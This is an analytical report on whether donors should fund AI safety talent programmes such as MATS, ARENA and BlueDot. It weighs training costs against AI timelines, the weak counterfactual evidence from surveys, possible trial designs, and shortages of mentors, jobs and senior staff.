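The other reply was that newcomers use AI too. Talent programmes attract very able people who have already been improving their skills with these models, and the models can fill gaps that once took years of study to close. This shortens the lag, but it also makes the newcomer's own contribution harder to see, because an experienced researcher could give the same task to the same model. The newcomer's contribution is how much better the work gets because they are involved.

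If the 50% estimate is right, training costs much more, but not so much that it stops being worth funding. If half of a programme's additional people never did anything useful, a year of work that cost $136,000 on the two-year timeline would cost $272,000. If two fifths of that half did equally valuable work outside research, it would cost about $194,000. Both figures are probably too high for a selective fellowship, because the commenter was talking about everyone who enters the field, and fellows are usually further along.

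### Which career stages to fund

In early 2025, people working on AI policy circulated advice to discount heavily any plan that needs several years of work, and to favour projects that could matter within the next few years. A related view is that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and American government policy on almost any timeline, while building one's career and growing the AI safety community suit medium to long timelines.

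"Growing the community" is too broad a category for this purpose, because it includes both a summer camp for 16-year-olds and a fellowship for experienced engineers. The table applies the mixed forecast from the cost calculation (a 30% chance that AI arrives in two years, 40% in five and 30% in 15) to people at different stages. The lags for the bootcamp routes were worked out above, and the others are assumptions.

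| Entrant | Lag | Expected usable years | Without the 15-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional | 6 months | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Bootcamp, then job | 10 months | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Bootcamp, fellowship, then job | 20 months | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| New PhD student | 2 years | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| School pupil | 5 years | 3.0 | 0 |

A school pupil still offers three expected years, all from the 15-year case. A donor who gives that case a 30% chance might reasonably fund a school programme if it cost less than half as much per additional person as a programme for professionals, but one who rules that case out should expect nothing from the pupils' later careers. One commenter pointed out that school pupils sometimes do useful work within a year, and a programme that could identify those few would look much better than it does in the table.

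How soon a PhD student does useful work depends on what they do during the degree. A five-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2026 ends in 2031, but a student who works on safety from the first year may publish something useful by 2028. One who spends the first two years on courses and an unrelated project loses most of the time that matters on short timelines. For such a student, paying for a year's break to do safety research, or hiring them outright, may be a better use of the money than funding the whole degree. Hobbhahn paused his PhD to join MATS.

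Experienced professionals have the shortest lag because they bring skills the field would otherwise have to teach. One commenter mentioned two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Not every profession carries over as well, and another commenter complained of meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone who leaves a job where they do a lot of good gives up that good, which a calculation limited to AI safety leaves out.

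Not all the programmes have moved towards professionals. ARENA's earlier rounds leaned towards mid-career software engineers, but 12 of the 26 people in its eighth round held or were studying for a doctorate, and only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Many of the academics hoped to leave academia for AI safety, so they may start useful work soon, but those who return to finish a degree will take longer.

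Bergal would like to see more programmes for mid-career professionals in the Bay Area and introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists. Both fit short timelines well. She also wants retreats for university students, and considers university groups and workshops for young people extremely neglected relative to what they have achieved. But they achieved this when students could finish their degrees before AI could do much research. The first year or two will have to count for more for students who join a group now, so the case for funding is strongest for groups that quickly get members into research, policy work or a job.

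## Whether the programmes change careers

The cost of an extra year of safety work depends heavily on the share of participants who would not have done that work without the programme, which nobody has measured well. In the earlier calculation, lowering that share from 20% to 5% quadrupled the training cost on every timeline.

Measuring whether a programme changes careers means finding its counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants do and what they would have done without it. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them work in AI safety two years later. If 75 would have done so anyway, the fellowship has added five people; if only 40 would have, it has added 40. In both cases, it can truthfully report that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety.

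Selective programmes probably admit many people who are already heading for careers in AI safety. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, and 26 people finished it. One of its two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and it advertises mostly where people already know something about the field. This is sensible, because a bootcamp that teaches machine learning could easily train people for capabilities work. But donors later judge ARENA by whether its participants go into AI safety, and it selects people partly on how likely they are to do so.

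A programme can change someone's career without enlarging the field, because she may take a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, and that candidate may go into banking instead. The programme adds a researcher only if the participant would not have entered the field without it and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone just as good. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the first condition.

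### Before-and-after surveys

ARENA surveys its participants at the start of the bootcamp and on the last day. The table compares its two most recent rounds. Participants gave the ratings themselves, out of 10.

| | ARENA 7.0 (January 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Finished the bootcamp | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
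| Skill in reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Skill in evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 8.3 to 8.7 | 7.4 to 8.7 |
| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
| Confirmed jobs on the last day | none reported | 6 |
| In a hiring process | 4 | 6 |
| Hiring processes that began because of ARENA | 1 | 2 |

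The gains in skill look large, but ARENA has published no figures for similar people who did not attend, some of whom would have spent the five weeks studying. Self-ratings are also a poor substitute for a test. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a harder version on the last day would measure skill more directly.

Participants in both rounds finished with the same average confidence that AI safety was the right field. Confidence rose more in the eighth round because its participants, many of them academics from other disciplines, started with less. Fewer than 30 people took part in each round, so this is weak evidence that a bootcamp does more for outsiders.

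The estimate of 9.6 weeks covers only the material from the four taught weeks, so ARENA more than doubled the speed of learning if participants guessed correctly. The benefit varied by subject. Participants thought reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks on their own, but evaluations only 1.3. For someone who would have learned everything anyway, the bootcamp saves 5.6 weeks. At the earlier estimate of $11,500 to $17,000 a person, each year of time saved costs roughly $107,000 to $158,000, which is about what it costs to employ someone. So ARENA's value must come mainly from people who would not have finished the material alone, or from the contacts and confidence participants gain. One participant doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material by themselves.

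The six confirmed jobs predate the bootcamp, so ARENA didn't cause them. Two participants entered hiring processes because of the bootcamp. ARENA calls these "counterfactual placements", but neither person had a job offer yet. Over both rounds, three of 55 participants, or about 5%, had entered a hiring process because of ARENA. The eventual effect could be larger, since most participants were still applying or planning to apply, or smaller if those three don't get the jobs.

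### Counting alumni

Fellowships have longer records than bootcamps, and most publish the share of alumni who work in the field. MATS (2026) repeats its figure of about 80% in a post for applicants, but doesn't explain how it tracked people. LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, advertises 90%. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni). Donors can't tell from these rates which programme has the largest effect, because the programme with the highest rate may admit the people who need it least.

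Outsiders find it hard to check the figures. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compiled more than 600 alumni profiles from several fellowships, but it could include only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it. The author also had to judge who counts as working in AI safety, and describes the results as directional.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems pursue the intended goals, or keeping them safe if they don't), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies that about 85 alumni didn't reply, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them did such work, to 90%, if all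 of them did.

MATS also asked about publications, and 78% of respondents said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS combines the two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents chose the weaker "possibly". It is also better evidence about papers than about careers, because a paper written with a MATS mentor on a subject the mentor suggested would be unlikely to exist without MATS, but its author might have written a different paper elsewhere.

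Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, not only to recruit people who would never have come. That is a reasonable aim on short timelines, but the survey suggests a modest gain. About 10% of alumni said MATS sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If we count these as 9 and 3.5 months, the average gain is about 1.4 months per person, compared with six months in the earlier example, where half of the participants would have joined a year later. But the survey measured publications rather than first jobs, so MATS may speed up careers by more than this.

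Thirty percent of MATS alumni would have attended without a stipend. One evaluation specialist reads this as a sign that MATS admits people who would have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to attend unpaid may still need the programme. They might give up the stipend because the mentor is so valuable.

The strongest evidence in the survey comes from founders. One respondent said Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Training 157 people at $40,800 each would cost about $6.4 million. A donor who accepts the claim about Apollo, and thinks Apollo is worth more than that, could consider all four programmes worthwhile on that basis alone. But founders can't observe what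 they would have done otherwise. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn was already doing safety research before he joined MATS, and he might have started something similar later.

An unsigned analysis of MATS data, of unclear origin, describes a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound on impact. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let people do more. A stronger CV or a reference can save an employer time in finding someone, but may otherwise add nothing to the field if another good candidate would have got the job.

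### Asking people already in the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it considered important for preventing global catastrophes. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their career paths, without giving them a list to choose from.

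In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. Of these, they named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Respondents could also name other influences, such as a partner or their own curiosity, so the share naming a programme could have been low. If it had been only 5%, the case for funding the programmes would look very weak.

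But the survey, like Bergal's individual histories, left out people who attended a university group and then went into other fields, so it can't show how often a group leads to a career in AI safety. Suppose 1,000 students attend such groups and 80 of them later work in the field and name the group as an influence. If 60 of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, the groups added 20 people, or 2% of those who attended, but if only 10 would have, the groups added 70. The survey would produce the same percentage in both cases.

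Someone who names a programme as an influence might also have changed careers without it. They might name a student group, a book, a conference and a friend, when any three of these would have been enough. People tend to remember their lives as a chain of decisive events, and those who hope for future grants may describe programmes that the funder supports too favourably.

80,000 Hours cites the survey to support its view that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. That may well be right, but the survey measures how many people in the field went through a programme and valued it. A donor needs to know how many of a programme's participants would not be in the field without it.

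### Estimates of the effect

Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated that 5–10% of participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, became researchers because of it, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. It compared this with about $53,000 for a year of funded self-study.

If the higher cost goes with the lower share, the camp costs about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so it can be cheap even if only one in ten participants becomes an additional researcher. A fellowship needs a larger effect to justify its cost. At $40,800 a place, a 5–10% effect would mean spending $408,000 to $816,000 for each additional researcher. A three-month fellowship probably changes people more than a part-time camp, but it also selects more strictly, so its effect could be higher or lower.

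The comparison with self-study is flawed too, because a $53,000 grant pays for a full year of someone's time, whereas camp participants still have to find money to continue afterwards. The $53,000 figure also doesn't account for people who would have studied without the grant. If half of the recipients would have, each additional year of study costs $106,000. Arb cautioned that AI Safety Camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to make a sudden leap into the field may not have needed the camp.

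Almost 1,000 of the people BlueDot Impact has reached now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would be equivalent to nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and 80,000 Hours notes that a full estimate would also have to account for future alumni, people who later leave the field, and the work of BlueDot's course facilitators.

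Nobody measured the 10% effect, which is used to illustrate that a small effect could still be worthwhile. With an effect of 1%, the same reasoning gives about ten careers. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take the course because they are already interested, so you can never know which of their later steps it caused.

Another reason to be cautious about the starting figure of nearly 1,000 is that 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people worked full-time in the whole field in 2025. Either almost everyone in AI safety has had some contact with BlueDot, or the field has grown quickly since that estimate, or the two counts define an AI safety role differently. If almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course, then having taken one does little to explain why any particular person works there.

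### What trials elsewhere have found

The usual way to measure a programme's effect on careers is a randomised trial. A programme with more suitable applicants than places admits some of them by lottery and tracks the careers of those it admitted and those it turned away. Because chance decides who gets in, the two groups should be alike in motivation and ability, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

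No AI safety talent programme appears to have published such a trial. The evaluation specialist mentioned above audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Astra, and found that none had published any comparison group. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, also without a comparison group, but it intends to follow up applicants it rejects from its next cohort.

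The closest trials come from animal advocacy. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how the charity Animal Advocacy Careers randomised access to two services. One was a careers call of about an hour, offered to 68 of 134 applicants. The other was a nine-week online course, offered to 161 of 321. Everyone else received an apologetic email. Six months after they applied, the charity surveyed invited and uninvited applicants about their attitudes, career plans and recent steps towards a more useful career.

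People the charity invited reported more progress on most measures, though neither service seemed to change attitudes. A check of LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after application also looked promising. However, more people dropped out of the control group than the invited group. If the least motivated people in one group stop answering, the groups are no longer alike and randomisation loses its main advantage. The LinkedIn check avoids this problem, but few people have time to change jobs within a year.

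Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. The trials were too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 67 people in each group, the trial of careers calls could reliably detect only differences of about 24 percentage points or more in an outcome such as whether someone changes jobs, so it could have missed a substantial effect. Its results also may not apply to mentoring programmes, since an hour's call is very different from three months with a mentor.

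The charity later tried to adjust its results for both the participant and the job. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) counted more than 50 course participants, out of more than 650 who signed up, who had found a relevant job, internship or volunteer role within six months. It acknowledged that this count ignores what would have happened anyway, so it created a unit roughly equal to making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average role at an animal charity. The unit measures the right thing, which is the difference the charity makes, but the scores are based on interviews and so still depend on what participants believe about their own careers.

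Lotteries can also work for selective programmes with mentors. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen ran a randomised trial with a network that helps high-performing students from across Africa apply to graduate programmes in economics by giving each student a mentor and covering a range of application costs. The network's programme is more like an AI safety fellowship than a careers call is, because it serves ambitious people at an important point in their careers.

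Experience with similar programmes gives reason to doubt the view of some people in AI safety that such trials are unnecessary because the programmes obviously work. Good teaching and enthusiastic participants don't guarantee that careers will change. Leaf, an organisation that introduces talented teenagers to high-impact careers, reported disappointing results for its 2023 Changemakers Fellowship in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*.

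### Comparing people near the cutoff

A cheaper method, called a regression discontinuity design, uses records that programmes already have. Most programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, especially if the scores are imprecise. If 60% of those who narrowly got in work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45% of those who narrowly missed, the programme probably raised the chance of working in AI safety by about 15 percentage points for applicants near the cutoff. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this method to study early-career research grants.

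The scores seem imprecise. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two people who did best had first been rated below average. Student groups report mixed results. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* of later engagement, while *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* it. The method works in either case, because it only requires that small score differences near the cutoff mean little.

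ARENA has made a comparison of this kind but has not published it. According to a staff member, attendance does affect people at the margin, though the effect might come from the signal ARENA sends to employers rather than from what it teaches. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot judge it without the numbers.

ARENA also has an unusual second comparison group, the 17 people it selected for its seventh and eighth rounds who couldn't attend. They passed the same selection process as the participants. Nine of the 34 people selected for the seventh round couldn't attend, nor could eight of the 35 selected for the eighth, who had personal reasons. (Elsewhere ARENA says it made 30 offers for the eighth round, but 35 fits the 27 people who started.) Looking up the careers of these 17 people would take an afternoon, though the comparison would be imperfect because someone might drop out because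 of a new job or an illness, and a few may have attended a later round.

MATS would be harder to study this way, because mentors choose their own fellows. According to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the mentors, and about 120 received offers. The cut to 600 is based on a score, but comparing applicants just above and below it would reveal little, because those just above it rarely get a place. A better study would compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person on that mentor's waiting list, and combine the results across mentors.

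Some rejected applicants apply again, and others go to a different fellowship. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, a related page from the same unsigned source, counts 569 of MATS's applicants, or about 26%, as people who had applied before. Comparing participants with rejected applicants would therefore show what one programme adds when many others exist, which is what a donor to that programme needs to know, but it would understate what all the programmes achieve together.

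Comparing applicants near the cutoff is useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, because the extra places would go to people near the cutoff. A common objection is that this method measures the wrong people. Someone with experience of ML4Good explained that it runs its bootcamps mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the comparison would not measure the effect on those three. However, the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

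### A study that could settle the question

The best study would begin with existing records, pooled from several programmes. Before looking at any results, the researchers would publish their definition of success, such as full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision. Someone who didn't know which applicants had got in would then check every applicant's career using public profiles. The outcome shouldn't include anything that only participants can do. A commenter on the Yale analysis pointed out that many of its engagement measures were tied to the fellowship itself, which makes fellows look more engaged. The programmes would also need a legal basis for using old applications for research, while new applicants could consent on the form.

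The programmes could then use a lottery for the next cohorts. Each would admit its clear favourites as usual, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among those it couldn't separate. People who lost the draw could receive a certificate saying they had met the standard. If they then did as well as the participants, the programme's main value would be in selecting people rather than teaching them. A third group could receive money to study or do research alone. At Arb's figure of $53,000 a year, the price of a MATS place would fund about nine months of this.

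The researchers should also ask employers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answers would provide the missing evidence about whether someone just as good would have taken the job.

The number of people such a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, if 70% of participants end up in AI safety.

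| In the field without the programme | Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 27 points | about 50 |
| 50% | 20 points | about 90 |
| 60% | 10 points | about 350 |
| 65% | 5 points | about 1,370 |

One large cohort could therefore detect a big effect, but detecting an effect of five or ten percentage points would require several programmes to work together. Comparing applicants on either side of an admissions cutoff would require even more applicants, because only those near the cutoff are informative.

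Kidd has several objections to a lottery at MATS. If AI as capable as people is only a few years away, every cohort matters, and slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the best mentors. Those mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with. MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. The objection about mentors is serious, but a lottery among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good would do little harm. MATS could also leave mentors who refuse out of the lottery.

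The delay matters most to donors who expect AI soon, who also most need the result. At the earlier limit of $100,000 per additional year of work, a donor who expects AI in two years needs at least 27% of MATS fellows to be additional. A trial with only 50 people in each group could detect an effect that large, but with recruitment and an 18-month follow-up, the result would arrive when the two years were nearly over. A donor who expects AI in five years has time to wait but needs only 9% of fellows to be additional, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 400 people in each group. Donors can avoid the wait by using existing records, since anyone who applied before April 2025 already has an 18-month career history to examine.

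## Whether people, jobs, mentors or money are scarce

Training more people makes the most sense if AI safety lacks people. Leaders in the field often say it does, but they can mean several different things, and a donor deciding whether to fund one more training place needs to know which.

| What is scarce | What you would expect to see | What another dollar of training does |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Few people apply for places and jobs | Brings in people the field needs |
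| People who meet the hiring standard | Many people apply, but vacancies stay open | Helps if it lifts people above the standard |
| Mentors and managers | Employers reject promising people because nobody has time to supervise them | Lengthens the queue, unless it trains managers |
| Funded posts | Good candidates and willing managers, but no salaries | Achieves little until someone pays for jobs |

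### Many applicants, few hires

AI safety research fellowships have plenty of applicants but still want better ones. Many accept fewer than 3% of those who apply, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring in the field. Yet many also leave places unfilled. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant.

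Applying also takes up candidates' time. One unsuccessful applicant to MATS recorded 22 hours of work in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025): four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Suppose that, of the 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, the 600 who reached the mentors each spent 22 hours and the rest spent four. The total would be 19,600 hours, about a third of the time that 120 fellows would then spend on 12 weeks of full-time research. Programmes could save some of this time by sharing applications, or by letting people whom another programme narrowly rejected go straight to an interview, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests. Either change would cost far less than a new fellowship.

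Employers report a similar mismatch. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship. 80,000 Hours reports that when IAPS tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people. People who run talent programmes say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies, they say, attract hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who meet the core requirements. They had a reason to stress this gap because they were announcing a new programme for non-researchers, but the IAPS case fits their account.

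The programmes help to create the imbalance between researchers and people who do other work. They are expected to have about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Even Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains people to run university groups, but most of its fellows have gone on to pursue research. Research usually pays better and produces papers that future employers can read, so someone good at organising has reasons to become a middling researcher instead.

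The field mostly lacks senior people and people with unusual combinations of skills. Kidd's list in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) includes research managers, founders, communicators and executives who have managed teams of 30 or more. Employers want senior operations staff with both professional experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find people with only one. Policy jobs can also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a home in Washington or Brussels, which rules out many otherwise suitable applicants.

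Information security is another gap. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, but very few programmes teach them. A donor who thinks the field has enough junior researchers could still fund a security course.

There are reasons to doubt some of these reported shortages. Much of the evidence comes from the same few people. 80,000 Hours relied largely on Kidd for its list, and the 2026 review also draws heavily on Kidd and MATS. The review found no solid evidence for the common claim that the field has too few founders. Employers may also be bad at recognising good candidates. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader blamed recruiters with little expertise, no agreed description of the skills each job needs, and a fear of mistakes that leads recruiters to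 favour people they already know. If that is right, some qualified people have already applied and been rejected, and better recruiters would find them sooner than another cohort could be trained.

### Who supervises the newcomers

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even an organisation with money to spare can't simply hire more juniors. It looks instead for someone who needs almost no supervision, and trusts a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with that person more than a degree, an interview or a publication. Fellowships lead to jobs partly because they give a known researcher three months to watch someone work.

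Mentors for the fellowships themselves seem easier to find. According to MATS's web page *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, which had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2 even as the programme grew.

These figures are consistent with the interviews, because mentoring a fellow takes much less time than managing an employee. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor for about three months, and its research managers do much of the remaining supervision. An employer has to supervise a new researcher for years. The field may therefore be able to mentor far more people than it can employ. If so, larger fellowships would mainly produce more candidates for the same few jobs.

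Funding a research manager who can supervise six junior researchers could create positions for six people who have already finished a fellowship. Training six more fellows, at Kidd's figure of $40,800 each, would cost $244,800 without creating any positions. Research managers don't have to be excellent researchers, and 80,000 Hours suggests recruiting project managers and executive coaches. Some of them could probably start within months, which matters a lot if timelines are short.

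AI is making the shortage of senior people worse. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers correct badly designed code written by AI, while juniors often accept it and somebody else has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about which research is worth doing. A fellow who starts in 2027 could spend much of that period learning a job that employers are about to stop offering. But these were impressions from 23 conversations, and nobody has systematically checked the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report.

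### How many jobs there are

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field. He listed organisations, estimated the number of full-time workers at each, and arrived at about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The technical workforce had been growing by 21% a year.

At that rate, the field would add about 130 technical jobs in a year. If people also left 10% of existing jobs, there would be about 190 openings, or roughly one for every ten research fellows trained in 2026.

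That estimate is too pessimistic, because McAleese counted only people at organisations he recognised as working on AI safety. This leaves out many academics and teams elsewhere. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley told him it had about 18 technical staff, but he had listed ten. If he undercounted every organisation by the same proportion, there would be one opening for every six fellows. The number of safety papers at leading machine learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, which also suggests that much relevant research happens outside the organisations on his list. By spring 2026, some people who run talent programmes were talking about a few thousand researchers, but no reliable count for 2026 has appeared.

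These numbers are all hard to reconcile with the high placement rates that fellowships report. If 80% of the year's 2,000 research fellows found AI safety work, the same share as among MATS's earlier alumni, they would add 1,600 people, about two and a half times McAleese's estimate of the entire technical workforce. Either jobs are multiplying much faster than they did up to 2025, or the share of fellows who find one will fall. Double counting of people who do two fellowships could explain only part of the difference.

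Repeat fellowships may be an early sign that there are more trained people than jobs. In the database of alumni profiles mentioned earlier, 72 of 647 people, or 11%, did another fellowship after the one under study. The figure was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England. Some repeat fellows may have been unable to find a job, while others may have wanted a better mentor or needed six months instead of three to change careers. The profiles don't show which. If the share rises as cohorts grow, donors may be paying for people to wait for jobs.

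Money for jobs is growing too. Coefficient Giving's projected AI giving for 2026 is at least $650 million higher than its 2025 giving. If half of the increase paid for staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, it would support 1,300 people for a year. The true number will be lower, since some grants cover several years and much of the money pays for computing. Even so, the increase is large enough that hiring at many nonprofits is more likely to be limited by supervision than by money for salaries. Some larger organisations are limited by internal headcount rules, which donors cannot change.

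The field could have too few jobs for its trainees and still have too few people for the problem. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year while the number working on technical AI safety grows by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers will halve in a little over six years. That is a reason to want a larger field, but training more people will enlarge it only if they find jobs.

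### When the best candidate is far ahead

According to 80,000 Hours, an employer may reject hundreds of people and leave a job open because ability is often heavy-tailed. This means that a few people achieve far more than everyone else, so the best candidate for a job may be much better than the second-best.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and their productivity follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best will score about 138 and the runner-up about 132. An employer who loses the best candidate can hire the runner-up and get only about 4% less output, which is far better than leaving the job empty.

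If the number of people who reach a given level of productivity falls by three-quarters each time that level doubles, the best applicant will typically be about 41% more productive than the second-best. Receiving 1,000 applications instead of 100 doesn't narrow this gap, because the larger pool raises the productivity of the top two by the same proportion. An employer can therefore have many applicants and still depend heavily on one of them.

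A programme can help the field even when its graduate takes a job that someone else would have filled. If the graduate is 41% better than that person, the field gains a good deal, and the runner-up may fill another vacancy. Most graduates won't be that far ahead, so a programme's benefit comes disproportionately from a few people.

Supporters of large programmes can argue that no one knows in advance who those few people are. In the heavy-tailed example, doubling the number of applicants makes the best one about 41% better, compared with less than 3% under the bell curve. Supporters of selective programmes can reply that spending $40,800 on each person to find a handful of exceptional people would be wasteful. Who is right depends on how well programmes can predict performance.

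Applications seem to predict performance poorly. In the unsigned analysis of MATS data, information from the application accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A commercial coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they then did. If we take 25% as typical and assume a bell curve, the top 5% of applicants by score would perform on average at about the 85th percentile of all applicants, compared with the 98th under perfect selection. Actual selection is probably somewhat better than this estimate, because only people who got in receive ratings, and they are more alike than the full pool of applicants.

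So the case is strongest for a cheap stage that takes many people, followed by an expensive one that takes few. SPAR, the part-time mentorship programme that Kairos runs, takes more than 200 people at a time and accepts about 20% of applicants, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. Participants can keep their jobs while a mentor sees what they can do. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people as a full fellowship but would produce less research. Others complained that even three months is too short to tell whether someone can work independently. A short trial can identify people who are clearly unsuitable, but it may miss those whose judgement only shows on a longer project.

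Better selection can't make up for a weak pool of applicants. Average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten across four MATS cohorts, even after MATS partly centralised its selection. According to the analysis, this was due more to the quality of the applicants than to how they were chosen. That gives donors a reason to fund outreach to experienced people who have never considered applying, rather than wider advertising to students.

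### What happens when research money grows quickly

Absorptive capacity is how much new money or how many new people a field can use before returns fall sharply. Economists have studied what happens when governments exceed it in science.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee used American survey data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists can't rise quickly, so a significant part of any increase goes to paying the same people more. He found that ignoring this could make research funding look 30–50% more effective than it was, and that private firms also had to pay more for the same scientists.

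In the extreme case, donors double the budget of a field with 1,000 researchers on $150,000 each, and nobody new can do the work. Pay rises to $300,000 and the amount of research stays the same. If training expands the workforce to 1,500, the same budget pays each researcher $200,000 and buys 50% more research. Goolsbee's finding therefore gives donors who plan to spend much more on research a reason to fund training as well, provided the trainees can do the work in time.

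Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, and no amount of money can produce more of them by next year. Juniors are easier to find, because the field can recruit from a huge pool of programmers and scientists. Fellowships have more applicants than places, which suggests that higher pay isn't needed to attract juniors. Much of the field's spending also goes on computing, and AI companies influence pay at least as much as philanthropists do.

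MATS raised its monthly stipend by 28% between its autumn 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts, although it already had far more applicants than places. The new money may therefore be raising pay without adding people, but it could be worth the cost if it attracts a few excellent people who would otherwise have gone to an AI company. A single stipend increase is too little evidence to tell.

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds most of the country's public medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stopped growing. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found that the rapid increase and the slowdown after it caused serious problems for researchers, particularly young ones. More scientists were competing for the same money, and the success rate of grant applications fell from around 30%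 to around 20% within a few years.

The demand for new people depends on how fast a field is growing as well as on its size. A field of 1,000 people that loses 5% a year and grows by 40% needs 450 recruits. If it then stops growing, it needs only 70 the next year, even though its budget hasn't fallen. Programmes that had expanded to train 450 people would have 380 places too many. AI safety is more exposed to a sudden drop in demand than medical research was, because its growth could stop if one foundation changed its mind. Its growth is also faster, as its largest funder expects to nearly triple its AI giving in a single year, whereas the NIH's budget took five years to double.

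A slump would usually do less damage to the people involved, though, than the NIH slowdown did to young scientists, many of whom had spent a decade on doctorates and temporary research posts. A software engineer who spends three months on a fellowship and can't find a safety job can normally return to software, at least while companies still hire software engineers.

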